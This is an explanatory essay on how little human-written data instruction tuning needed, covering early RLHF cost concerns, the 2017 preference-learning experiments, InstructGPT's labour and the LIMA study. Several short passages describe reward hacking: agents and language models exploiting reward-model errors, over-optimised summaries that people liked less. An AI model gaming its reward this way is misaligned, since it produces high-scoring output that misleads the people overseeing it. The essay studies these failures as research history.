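# How little human-written data instruction tuning turned out to need

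## What did early alignment plans expect human feedback to cost?

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from text that people wrote for other purposes, such as web pages, books and computer code. To turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions, developers train it further, partly with the help of people who write example answers or judge the model's own. Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups found that surprisingly few example answers could be enough. OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 13,000, a model called LIMA used 1,000, and a method called URIAL used three, which it puts in the prompt without training the model further.

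Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, had long worried that human input was scarce and expensive, and their early plans put much effort into using it sparingly. Whether that worry still holds, given the small amounts of data in these results, depends on which kind of human input it concerned, so we first need to describe the stages of training.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

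A language model is first pretrained on an enormous quantity of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting each next token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before. The resulting base model treats an instruction as the opening of a document and continues it. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, an OpenAI web page from January 2022, gives an example from GPT-3, then the company's best-known model. GPT-3 responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences" with similar requests to explain gravity, the theory of relativity, the big bang and evolution.

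This is a decent guess at the next lines of a web page, and much stronger base models do similar things. Lambert's (2025) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organisations and some calendar trivia about 2009. The model contained the fact but had no particular tendency to give it and stop.

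Post-training is all training after pretraining, and its first stage is usually instruction tuning. People write demonstrations, each pairing an instruction with a response, and the model learns to imitate the responses using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. For the moon prompt, someone might write three friendly sentences about a rocket, two astronauts and a walk on grey dust. After enough demonstrations, the model tends to respond to an instruction with an answer.

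A demonstration shows one acceptable response but not how other responses compare with it. Preference comparisons provide that information. Suppose the instruction-tuned model writes two answers to the moon prompt, one about the lunar module's descent engine and one about two men who bounced around because they weighed so little there. A person only has to mark the second as better for a six-year-old. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023), a main reason to use feedback is that it is much easier to provide than a demonstration and doesn't require the person to be good at the task.

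Nobody could compare all the answers that a model writes in the course of training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would choose. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, r. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, converts the scores of responses A and B into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

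The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and reward. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model can now write thousands of accounts of the moon landing and have each one scored without a person reading it. The scores only approximate what people want, so a model trained against them for too long can end up producing high-scoring answers that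 read badly. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in this order, and InstructGPT's answer to the moon prompt begins "People went to the moon".

### Why feedback looked expensive

Paul Christiano, who later led the best-known early experiment with RLHF, wrote about the expense of human judgement on a blog about "AI control", his term at the time for roughly what people now call alignment. His essay *Efficient feedback*, on the site Arbital, starts with image classification, where researchers label a set of photographs once and train as many models on it as they like.

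Demonstrations have the same advantage, but Christiano explains why he would not settle for them. His example is a question-answering system trained on a database of questions with human answers. This training gives little or no credit to any answer that differs from the human one. It also pushes the system to answer as a person would, even when it would do better to use stiff but clear language, admit ignorance of some common-sense fact, or give an obviously incomplete answer. In a real conversation, the system also soon meets questions that aren't in the database, for instance when users respond to its mistakes by explaining in detail what went wrong.

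The alternative is to have people score the answers the system actually produces. This deals with all of those complaints, but the scores are specific to that system. A written explanation of the moon landing can be used to train later models, whereas a judgement that this model's second answer was better than its first may be of little use for a successor that would write neither. Even within one training run, the answers change as the system improves, so people have to keep judging.

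Christiano called the resulting expense "a particularly hard constraint for AI control". He thought more human interaction during training was generally better for control, and some of the approaches he had in mind needed a lot of it. If interaction is expensive, those approaches are less competitive than ones that involve people less. He added that the expense was already a serious obstacle to research.

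The essay gives no dollar figures or label counts. In Christiano's argument, the scarce resource is judgement of a model's own behaviour, so a later success with very few demonstrations doesn't directly address his argument.

His first suggestion for saving labour was to train an evaluator to predict human ratings, then use it to train the system while people continued to supply the evaluator with ratings. He leaned towards comparisons over absolute scores, because people would have to keep readjusting a scale as answers got better. The idea was simple, but he suspected it would be hard to make it work well.

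Learning from human comparisons worked rather well, at least on games and simulated robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) ran three processes side by side. In the first, an agent (the system in training) acted and learned from the current reward model. In the second, a person watched pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each clip one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The third refitted the reward model to these comparisons. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge a typical pair.

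On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the task's true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons for each game. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward, with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

Without a reward model, a person would have had to react to everything the agent did. An Atari run lasted 50 million timesteps, but a person compared only 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, or 275,000 timesteps in total. The reward model therefore reduced the feedback needed by a factor of about 180 if one counts the timesteps a person saw, or about 9,000 if one counts comparisons. Christiano and colleagues summarise the reduction as "roughly 3 orders of magnitude".

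They then compared the cost of the remaining human labels with the cost of computing. An Atari run took about a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor and cost around $25. Five thousand labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. They wrote that they were "already hitting diminishing returns" on further savings in human input. The figures support this, since halving the labels would cut the total from $61 to $43, and eliminating them would still leave $25.

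That conclusion holds when untrained people on the minimum wage make five-second judgements, and their pay is compared with the computing cost of a small network. We can't infer much from it about the cost of an expert's time. Researchers remained interested in reducing the number of comparisons after RLHF moved to language models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports an algorithm that "dramatically improves" the data efficiency of RLHF by updating both the reward model and the language model as human choices come in.

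### Four readings of the constraint

A shortage of one input is binding if more of that input would improve the result and more of the others would not. A human label is any unit of human input to training, whether a demonstration, a comparison or a score. The claim that human labels are the binding constraint can mean at least four things, which call for different remedies.

- **Number.** There are too few labels for the model to learn what people want, and more of the same kind would help.
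- **Cost.** People could supply the labels, but the time or the money runs out first.
- **Coverage.** The labels miss the situations that matter. A model whose training included only friendly questions about the moon landing meets a user who insists that NASA faked it.
- **Competence.** The judges cannot tell good from bad. Most adults can judge whether a six-year-old would follow an explanation of the moon landing, and few can check a calculation of the lander's descent.

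Christiano's essay is mainly about cost, though he also raises coverage when he complains that real conversations stray from the database. The 2017 experiments also support the view that cost was the main concern, in that they show the cost falling until it no longer dominated.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest treatment of how much feedback would be needed. It is a DeepMind research agenda for systems that learn a reward model from their user and then train on it. "Amount of feedback" is the first of the five challenges it lists, ahead of feedback distribution, reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes and the gap between the reward and the behaviour it produces. Leike and colleagues note that a lookup table would be enough with unlimited data of the right kind. They ask whether a reward model can become accurate enough on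 the data that people can label "within a realistic budget", so the number of labels matters to them because the budget limits it. Although they list the amount of feedback first, they reserve the phrase "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling" for a form of reward hacking in which an agent exploits errors in the reward model to score highly for behaviour nobody wanted.

In their account, the number of labels needed depends on how well the model generalises. They suggest that an agent effective at broad real-world tasks may already have had to learn concepts such as fairness, cooperation and what other people think. If so, the effort of teaching it what a user wants "could be much smaller" than that of teaching those concepts from scratch. The agents of 2017 had no such head start, because they began with random weights. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of all comparisons were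 of clips from a network that had not yet learned anything. The suggestion looks prescient now that base models are trained on a large share of humanity's writing.

Leike and colleagues thought this was possible, but warned that systems that don't generalise the way humans do may solve tasks in surprising or undesirable ways, in which case even a large quantity of labels may not be enough. They also named two ways to use existing video and prose, unsupervised pretraining and manual annotation. They estimated that annotating the feature-length films listed on the Internet Movie Database, some 500,000 hours, would cost about $50 million, assuming ten hours of work per hour of film at $10 an hour.

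The best evidence for the coverage reading comes from a side experiment in the 2017 paper. Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it, and the agents did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless identical volleys. A shortage of labels can't explain this, since the Atari agents had 5,000 against the usual 5,500. Neither can poor judgment, since a program that knew the true score made the comparisons. The agents failed because their play changed during training and reached situations that no comparison had covered, where the reward model was unreliable.

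Leike and colleagues add a harder requirement, which is that a reward model should also be right about situations the agent has never been in. They include this because some situations, such as a robot injuring a bystander, should not happen even once just to get a label.

The 2017 results on raters' competence are somewhat mixed. The team assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so the model never predicts a choice with more than 95% confidence. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked as well as the same number of program-generated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer program-generated labels. In Qbert, agents with human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting agent beat one trained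 with the same kind of algorithm on the game's real score.

Leike and colleagues were thinking of much harder cases, such as machine code, a corporate network, a folded protein, or a new gene in an ecosystem. Unaided people cannot evaluate outcomes there, so more labels from them would not help. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, which trains assistants on easier tasks first and then uses them to help people judge harder ones. For example, someone judging a machine-written fantasy novel would get a plot summary, a grammar check and notes on the characters from other agents. They assume that, for most tasks worth doing, evaluating the result is easier than producing it, and they leave open whether an assistant's mistakes would grow from one round to the next.

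Leike and colleagues noted that demonstrations for imitation might cost much more than feedback, because they have to come from people who are expert at the task, while non-experts can often give feedback. They were unsure whether imitation would need more or less data than reward modeling.

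## How much human labour went into InstructGPT?

OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, according to Wang and Chen's (2022) slides for a Princeton course, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. It found them through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000. OpenAI used another 31,000 or so prompts for reinforcement learning, without any human answers or rankings.

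The small number that people usually quote for InstructGPT is the 13,000, which covers the demonstrations only.

### Writing the demonstrations

Customers had typed some of the prompts into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models, and the contractors made up others. OpenAI removed duplicates and took at most 200 prompts from each customer. The contractors then wrote responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the whole collection, going through it 16 times.

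*From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), a survey of alignment goals, also gives the figure of 13,000. On launch day Jan Leike, by then at OpenAI, gave Kahn (2022) a looser figure of "a few tens of thousands of examples", reported in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*. The survey adds that high labour costs always limit the supply of demonstrations, and that people struggle to write good ones for some tasks. Leike and his DeepMind colleagues had expected this in 2018.

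### What a ranking is worth

In the second stage, the instruction-tuned model generated between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking replaces 6 to 36 separate comparisons. The table shows how many comparisons 33,000 prompts would yield if every prompt had the same number of responses.

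| Responses ranked | Pairs per prompt | Pairs from 33,000 prompts | Comparisons needed to find the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 198,000 | 5 |
| 6 | 15 | 495,000 | 10 |
| 9 | 36 | 1,188,000 | 19 |

The real total is therefore between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These are not independent labels, as the last column suggests. If one account of the moon landing ranks above a second, and the second ranks above a third, the first must rank above the third. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, but 19 well-chosen comparisons are always enough to find the right order, and the results for the other 17 pairs follow from those.

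Even the pairs that don't follow from one another share a prompt, draw on the same few answers, and reflect one contractor's taste. If that contractor dislikes exclamation marks, an answer full of them may lose all eight of its comparisons for the same reason.

If developers shuffle all the pairs together as though they were separate examples, each response turns up in as many as K−1 updates to the reward model. The model then overfits, learning the peculiarities of those responses and doing worse on new ones. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports severe overfitting in reward models trained on scientists' judgements of research hypotheses. When the data included pairs that followed from other pairs, accuracy came close to 90% in training but stayed below 60% in testing, where guessing would get 50%. The researchers left such pairs out.

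OpenAI kept all the pairs but processed those from one prompt together and took their average. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is for one prompt:

loss = −[1 / (K(K−1)/2)] × the sum over all pairs of log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

Here σ(r(better) − r(worse)) is the Bradley-Terry probability of the contractor's choice, so the loss is small when the reward model fits those choices well. The division at the front keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting for more than a prompt with four. Lambert gives this as one of the two purposes of the averaging, along with reducing overfitting. Processing a prompt's pairs together also saves computing, because the reward model scores each of the nine responses once, whereas 36 separate pairs would take 72 scorings.

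It therefore makes more sense to say the contractors supplied 33,000 rankings than a million comparisons. Even on this stricter count, there were about two and a half rankings for every demonstration, and each ranking required reading at least four answers.

### Reinforcement learning, and the hours

The prompts for the third stage all came from customers, and the reward model scored the responses, so this stage required no work from the contractors. Wang and Chen count this among the method's advantages over instruction tuning.

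The scores are only reliable for some outputs, though. The reward model had learned from text by the instruction-tuned model, and reinforcement learning gradually moves the model away from writing like that. The Atari agents of 2017 ran into a similar problem when all of their comparisons came at the start. OpenAI's remedy was a penalty for drifting too far. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI project, write the penalised reward R for a response y to a prompt x as:

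R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

The fraction divides the response's probability under the model in training (π_RL) by its probability under the instruction-tuned model (π_SFT). If the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is zero, and there is no penalty. If the model in training is ten times as likely to give the response, the penalty is about 2.3β. Developers choose β, and a larger value keeps the model closer to the instruction-tuned one.

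OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that InstructGPT used "about 20,000 hours of human feedback". That is 500 hours for each of 40 people, or roughly three months of full-time work. If all of it had gone into the 46,000 demonstrations and rankings, each would have taken 26 minutes on average. OpenAI doesn't break the total down, and some of the time may have gone into other work, such as evaluating finished models, so 26 minutes is probably too high.

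Still, this labour was very different from the three-to-five-second judgements of 2017, when five hours of labelling was enough for an Atari game. InstructGPT took about 20,000 hours, or 4,000 times as long. At the US minimum wage, which Christiano and colleagues used for their estimate, that would cost about $145,000. OpenAI could afford several times that, so cost didn't limit this project in the way Christiano had feared.

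### An earlier project on a single task

For just one task, summarising Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, Stiennon's team at OpenAI had collected more separate judgements than InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings. The team didn't have to pay anyone to write demonstrations, because Reddit users often end a long post with their own summary, under the heading "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). After filtering, the team had 123,169 posts with summaries.

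Most of the work went into the 64,832 comparisons, which took thousands of hours of labelling and a lot of the researchers' time. In an earlier project, labellers had been happy with summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular feedback. By the end, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

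The comparisons made a large difference. Labelers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights), trained with human feedback, to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, with supervised training on the Reddit summaries but no human feedback, the figure was 43%. The feedback models tended to write longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered their scores by only about five points.

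The experiment can't quite show that comparisons are a better use of people's time than demonstrations, because the demonstrations were whatever Reddit users had written. A fair test would have had the labelers spend the same number of hours writing good summaries, which the researchers say they couldn't afford.

Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data improved the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, so eight times the labour improved it by a little over 3%. Doubling the size of the reward model improved accuracy by about 1.8%. With all of the data, a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model came close to the accuracy of a single human judge. More comparisons would have helped a little, but their number was not the main limit on accuracy, since a larger model helped more.

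The quality of the reward model also affected the summaries. When the team optimised hard against an early version, with only a weak penalty for drift, the summaries improved at first and then got worse. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

InstructGPT used about half as many rankings as the summarisation project used comparisons, although each ranking covered more text. The rankings had to be enough for anything OpenAI's customers might ask for, including stories, explanations and answers to questions.

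### What the labour bought

In the best-known result, OpenAI's labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT models both on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and on prompts sent to InstructGPT, so the advantage didn't come only from prompts in InstructGPT's own style. They still preferred InstructGPT when OpenAI gave GPT-3 an introductory text meant to put it into an instruction-following mode.

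This result came from all three stages together. In the evaluations Wang and Chen describe, the models trained with reinforcement learning beat the model trained only on demonstrations, though the demonstration-only model made up facts less often. InstructGPT is therefore weak evidence that 13,000 demonstrations are enough for a good assistant. LIMA was a more direct test because it used 1,000 demonstrations and no preference comparisons.

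OpenAI also checked whether InstructGPT had merely learned to please its 40 labelers. It hired other labelers, who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Reward models trained on the judgements of some labelers also predicted the judgements of others well. This is reassuring, but the new labelers came from the same two companies, and OpenAI cautions that the results don't guarantee a match with the preferences of any broader group.

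Perhaps the most instructive comparison is with FLAN and T0, whose developers obtained their instruction data with much less labour. Researchers had spent years building public datasets for tasks such as translation and answering questions about a passage. FLAN's developers took 62 of these datasets and wrote ten templates for each, such as a sentence asking for a translation, to turn the existing entries into instructions with answers. With these 620 templates, they could convert entire datasets without anyone writing a new answer. T0 used much the same approach with a different type of model.

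OpenAI's labelers preferred InstructGPT to both. According to Wang and Chen, public datasets mostly contain tasks that a program can mark automatically, whereas OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. A model can be trained on a huge number of short answers with one correct wording and still not learn how to explain the moon landing to a child. This suggests that the public datasets lacked coverage rather than examples. But the comparison favoured InstructGPT, because the test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, as did many of its training prompts. InstructGPT had also been trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better demonstrations.

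Even after the contractors' work, InstructGPT tended to accept false premises in a question and sometimes hedged at length when there was a clear answer. It also did worse when an instruction had several conditions, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. OpenAI reported that the model made up facts less often than GPT-3 but that its text was only slightly less toxic.

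### Did the training teach or unlock?

OpenAI suggested that the process "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. It argued that the additional training could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. This is an early version of what researchers later called the superficial alignment hypothesis.

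Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put the compute for the additional training even lower, at about 0.31% of pretraining. They also estimated its value by asking how much more pretraining a model without it would need to do equally well. The answer was more than 3,900 times as much for following instructions and more than 130 times as much on some other language benchmarks, but on many there was no gain. They don't have much confidence in any single estimate, and the 0.31% figure doesn't include human labour.

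The uneven pattern fits OpenAI's reading fairly well. If the training had made the model more knowledgeable or better at reasoning, one would expect it to improve on most benchmarks, not just get enormously better at doing what the user asked. Some scores on academic tasks fell until OpenAI mixed a little of the original pretraining text back into reinforcement learning.

The argument from the small share of compute is weaker. The same survey by Davidson and colleagues includes Toolformer, a language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. That training took about 0.1% as much compute as its pretraining, a smaller share than InstructGPT's, yet using those tools looks a lot like a new skill. So a small amount of training can apparently teach a new skill, and it is necessary to consider what the model learned as well as how little training it had.

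The most suggestive evidence is that InstructGPT could follow some instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although OpenAI describes it as trained to follow instructions in English. The contractors' demonstrations can hardly have taught it those languages, so it must have learned them in pretraining.

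## What did LIMA achieve with 1,000 examples?

If post-training mainly unlocks abilities that a model already has, InstructGPT may not have needed all of its 13,000 demonstrations and 33,000 rankings. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), most of them at Meta, tested this hypothesis in *LIMA*, short for "less is more for alignment".

LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text includes forum quarrels, exam papers, recipes and patient explanations, and a base model can continue a prompt in any of these styles. GPT-3 continued the moon prompt as a list of similar prompts. According to the hypothesis, it could already have produced the patient explanation, and alignment only had to make that kind of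 text its usual response. "Alignment" here means turning a base model into a helpful assistant, which is much narrower than what Christiano and Leike were worried about.

If alignment is largely a matter of style, then "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to teach it. To test this, the team trained a strong base model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference comparisons or reinforcement learning, and compared it with products whose developers had used far more data.

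Success would support the hypothesis but not prove it, because a small dataset can sometimes teach a new skill too, as Toolformer's brief training in using a calculator suggests.

### Two earlier results

For the corollary, Zhou's team cites *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, by Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021). Kirstain's team trained versions of Google's T5 model, with up to 3 billion parameters, on 32 to 2,048 examples of a single task. How much extra examples helped depended heavily on the type of task.

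On BoolQ, where the model reads a passage and answers yes or no, a T5 model with 800 million parameters scored 65% after 32 examples and 77% after 128, roughly matching GPT-3, which is over 200 times larger. On TriviaQA, which provides no passage, the same T5 model scored 12.0% after 32 examples and 10.7% after 2,048, while GPT-3 scored 71.2%. Kirstain and colleagues suggest that a few examples can teach a model a strategy for using information in the prompt, whereas answering a trivia question requires a fact the model has already stored.

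This fits the hypothesis's claim about knowledge fairly well. It is weaker evidence about how small a dataset can be, because scores on the reading tasks were still rising at 2,048 examples.

The other precedent is closer to LIMA in spirit. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, changed how GPT-3 handled sensitive subjects with only 80 question-and-answer pairs. At OpenAI, they chose eight subjects, such as terrorism, relationships and health, and wrote down the position they wanted the model to take on each. They wrote the questions and hired a professional writer to answer them. Seventy questions covered broad topics, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and ten addressed weaknesses they had seen in the model.

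They trained eight sizes of GPT-3 on these 80 answers, and trained control models on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia to test whether any well-written text would have the same effect. Human raters, who didn't know which model had written each answer, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the intended position. The models trained on the 80 answers scored higher than both the base models and the controls, and the advantage grew with model size. Only 6 of the 40 test questions resembled one in the training data. When asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, the base model answered yes and began giving reasons, while the trained model answered that there were no moral or ethical grounds for it.

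The gains weren't always large. The average rating for answers about terrorism rose from 3.26 to 3.47, and for answers about sexual activity from 2.98 to 3.40. OpenAI was nevertheless surprised that so little data worked, according to its *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), which also raises the question of how well the method would work on real users' prompts.

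Solaiman and Dennison reported the finding most relevant to LIMA in an appendix. When they trained the largest GPT-3 on growing numbers of examples, its punctuation, answer length and tendency to answer the question, which are all matters of format, had mostly settled by about 60 examples. They speculated that the model was extrapolating from similar text in its pretraining data, which is close to the explanation Zhou's team gave two years later.

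### The thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts with responses in the consistent style of a helpful assistant. They took 750 examples from websites, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, a public collection of language tasks. The last column of the table, calculated from the average lengths, gives each source's share of the total response text.

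| Source | Examples | Average prompt (tokens) | Average response (tokens) | Share of response text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 | 15% |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 | 15% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 34 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 | 1% |
| The researchers | 200 | 40 | 334 | 10% |

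The whole set is about 750,000 tokens. More than half of the response text comes from wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, though its share in training was probably somewhat lower because the team cut each text off at 2,048 tokens.

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on each other's posts. The team sampled fairly evenly across its communities so that programming, the most popular subject, wouldn't dominate. Within each community they took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, then the top answer to each if it scored at least 10. They dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. They removed links and images but kept lists and blocks of code.

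wikiHow needed less filtering because its moderators are strict. The team picked a category at random and then an article within it, used the title as the prompt and changed openings such as "This article" to "The following answer". Reddit needed more care, since its users often vote for the funniest reply instead of the most useful one, so the researchers chose the 150 stories and poems by hand.

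The researchers wrote 200 of the examples themselves, basing the prompts on their own interests or their friends'. They answered in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Preliminary experiments had suggested that this consistency helped. Thirteen of the prompts were toxic or malicious, and for those the researchers wrote partial or full refusals. At an average of 334 tokens each, the 200 answers total about 50,000 words.

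### Choosing a checkpoint by hand

The base model was Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Training went through the 1,000 examples 15 times in batches of 32, for about 470 weight updates.

Developers usually stop training a model when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't trained on, starts to rise. LIMA's perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose as training continued, which would normally indicate overfitting, yet its answers improved. The researchers therefore looked at its answers to 50 further prompts of their own and chose a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from between the 5th and 10th passes through the training data.

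People compared versions of LIMA on 50 prompts and kept the one whose answers they liked best, so the usual description of it as a model trained on 1,000 examples is slightly too simple. This is a small amount of human judgement compared with InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings, but it is the same kind, and the team had no automatic measure that could replace it.

### The comparison with GPT-4 and others

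In the main test, crowd workers saw each of 300 prompts with two answers, one from LIMA and one from another model, and marked which answer, if either, was significantly better. The other models included GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, all as they stood in April 2023.

| Rival | LIMA better or no clear difference | Rival better |
|---|---|---|
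| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |
| Claude | 46% | 54% |
| Bard | 58% | 42% |
| DaVinci003 | 65% | 35% |

The paper's abstract gives the GPT-4, Bard and DaVinci003 figures from the middle column. They are easy to misread as win rates, but they also count ties in LIMA's favour. GPT-4's answer was preferred on 57% of prompts, so it beat LIMA fairly clearly. People also preferred Bard's answer more often than LIMA's, and LIMA's figure against Bard reaches 58% only because it includes ties. With 300 prompts, chance alone could move each figure by five or six points in either direction.

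The results were similar when GPT-4 was the judge. It preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time, and it agreed with the crowd workers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

Even on a careful reading, this was an impressive result in 2023. A model with 1,000 demonstrations and no RLHF was at least competitive with commercial assistants and did better than DaVinci003. But DaVinci003 and LIMA started from different base models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the 1,000 examples from that of LLaMA's pretraining. To show that RLHF added little, the team would have had to apply it to LLaMA 65B and compare the result with LIMA.

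In one comparison, the LIMA team held the base model constant. They trained LLaMA 65B on the 52,000 machine-written examples in the Alpaca dataset, and people tended to prefer LIMA's answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches this lesson as "The LIMA Principle", according to which 1,000 carefully curated examples can match more than 50,000 noisy ones. The qualifier "noisy" is needed because the result doesn't show how 1,000 good examples compare with 50,000 good ones.

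The test prompts may have helped LIMA a little. Members of the research team wrote 230 of them, and the other 70 came from Reddit. A different group had written the training prompts, but the paper acknowledges "significant contact between the groups" beforehand, which led to some shared assumptions. The commercial rivals, though, may have had millions of real users' prompts to learn from.

The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers without comparing them to another model's. Half were excellent, and six didn't meet the prompt's requirements. Most of these prompts were similar to a training example, such as another request for advice or a letter. On 20 prompts with no similar training example, four answers failed and nine were excellent. That is slightly worse, but with so few prompts the difference could easily be chance. One of these 20 prompts was a request to order a large pizza from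 Domino's. LIMA's answer included a placeholder instead of a link, instructions for filling a cart and a statement that it couldn't place the order itself.

### Variety, quality and quantity

To investigate why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues ran smaller experiments with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and used ChatGPT to grade its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

To test the effect of prompt variety, the LIMA team trained one model on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples and another on 2,000 from wikiHow. Both sources have good answers, but every wikiHow prompt is a "how to" question. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. The team acknowledges that the two sites also differ in other ways.

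LIMA tested the effect of quality by removing the filters from the Stack Exchange data, which lowered the score by half a point. Increasing the amount of filtered Stack Exchange data up to 16-fold left the score about level. The paper concluded that more examples might not help by themselves, and that the variety of prompts mattered more, provided the answers stayed good.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the flat curve is weaker evidence against large datasets than it looks. All the extra data came from one source, so it added more questions of a kind the model had already seen, but no poems, letters or conversations. The experiment also used a much smaller model than LIMA.

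The grading is a bigger problem. ChatGPT graded answers on whether they were relevant, clear, complete and detailed, and its instructions reserved the top grade for answers with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. No grade depended on correctness. A model could therefore have learned much from the additional data without its score changing, if its answers were already well laid out. The half-point gain from filtering has a similar weakness, because the filters selected long answers and the grader rewarded detail.

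### Thirty conversations

Each of the 1,000 examples had only one prompt and one response, so the team tested whether LIMA could hold a conversation. Surprisingly, it could refer back to earlier messages, but in 6 of 10 conversations it failed to follow an instruction within three exchanges.

The LIMA team then added 30 conversations to the data, 10 they wrote themselves and 20 they edited from Stack Exchange comments, and fine-tuned the pretrained LLaMA model again on the combined set. In 10 conversations based on the same prompts as before, failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%.

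This is probably the paper's best evidence for the hypothesis. The 30 conversations more likely showed the model when to use what it had learned from the dialogue in its pretraining data than taught it how conversation works. The test was small, though, and turns within a conversation aren't independent, since one misunderstanding can spoil later answers.

The team saw something similar with documents that need a particular structure. When asked for a coffee-shop marketing plan under five named headings, an early version of LIMA summarized what such a plan would include. After the team added six examples of structured writing to the training data, none of them a marketing plan, the model filled in the headings as asked.

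Both results also show that the original examples were enough for single answers but not for conversation. Someone had to notice the gap and write examples to fill it. Of the four readings of the constraint, coverage fits this case, and a very small number of labels fixed the problem.

LIMA's responses could be well written but wrong. In one conversation, a user asked a version of LIMA with no dialogue training to imagine watching the Apollo 11 landing. It generated a coherent scene in which Buzz Aldrin stepped onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong, although its earlier output in the conversation had correctly put Armstrong first.

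### The labour in the data

LIMA needed far less paid labelling than InstructGPT, but it still relied on a lot of unpaid human work. Volunteers wrote the 400 Stack Exchange answers, and other volunteers voted on them. Each answer had a score of at least 10, so together they received at least 4,000 upvotes, not counting the votes on answers that weren't selected. wikiHow's contributors and moderators had done comparable work on its articles.

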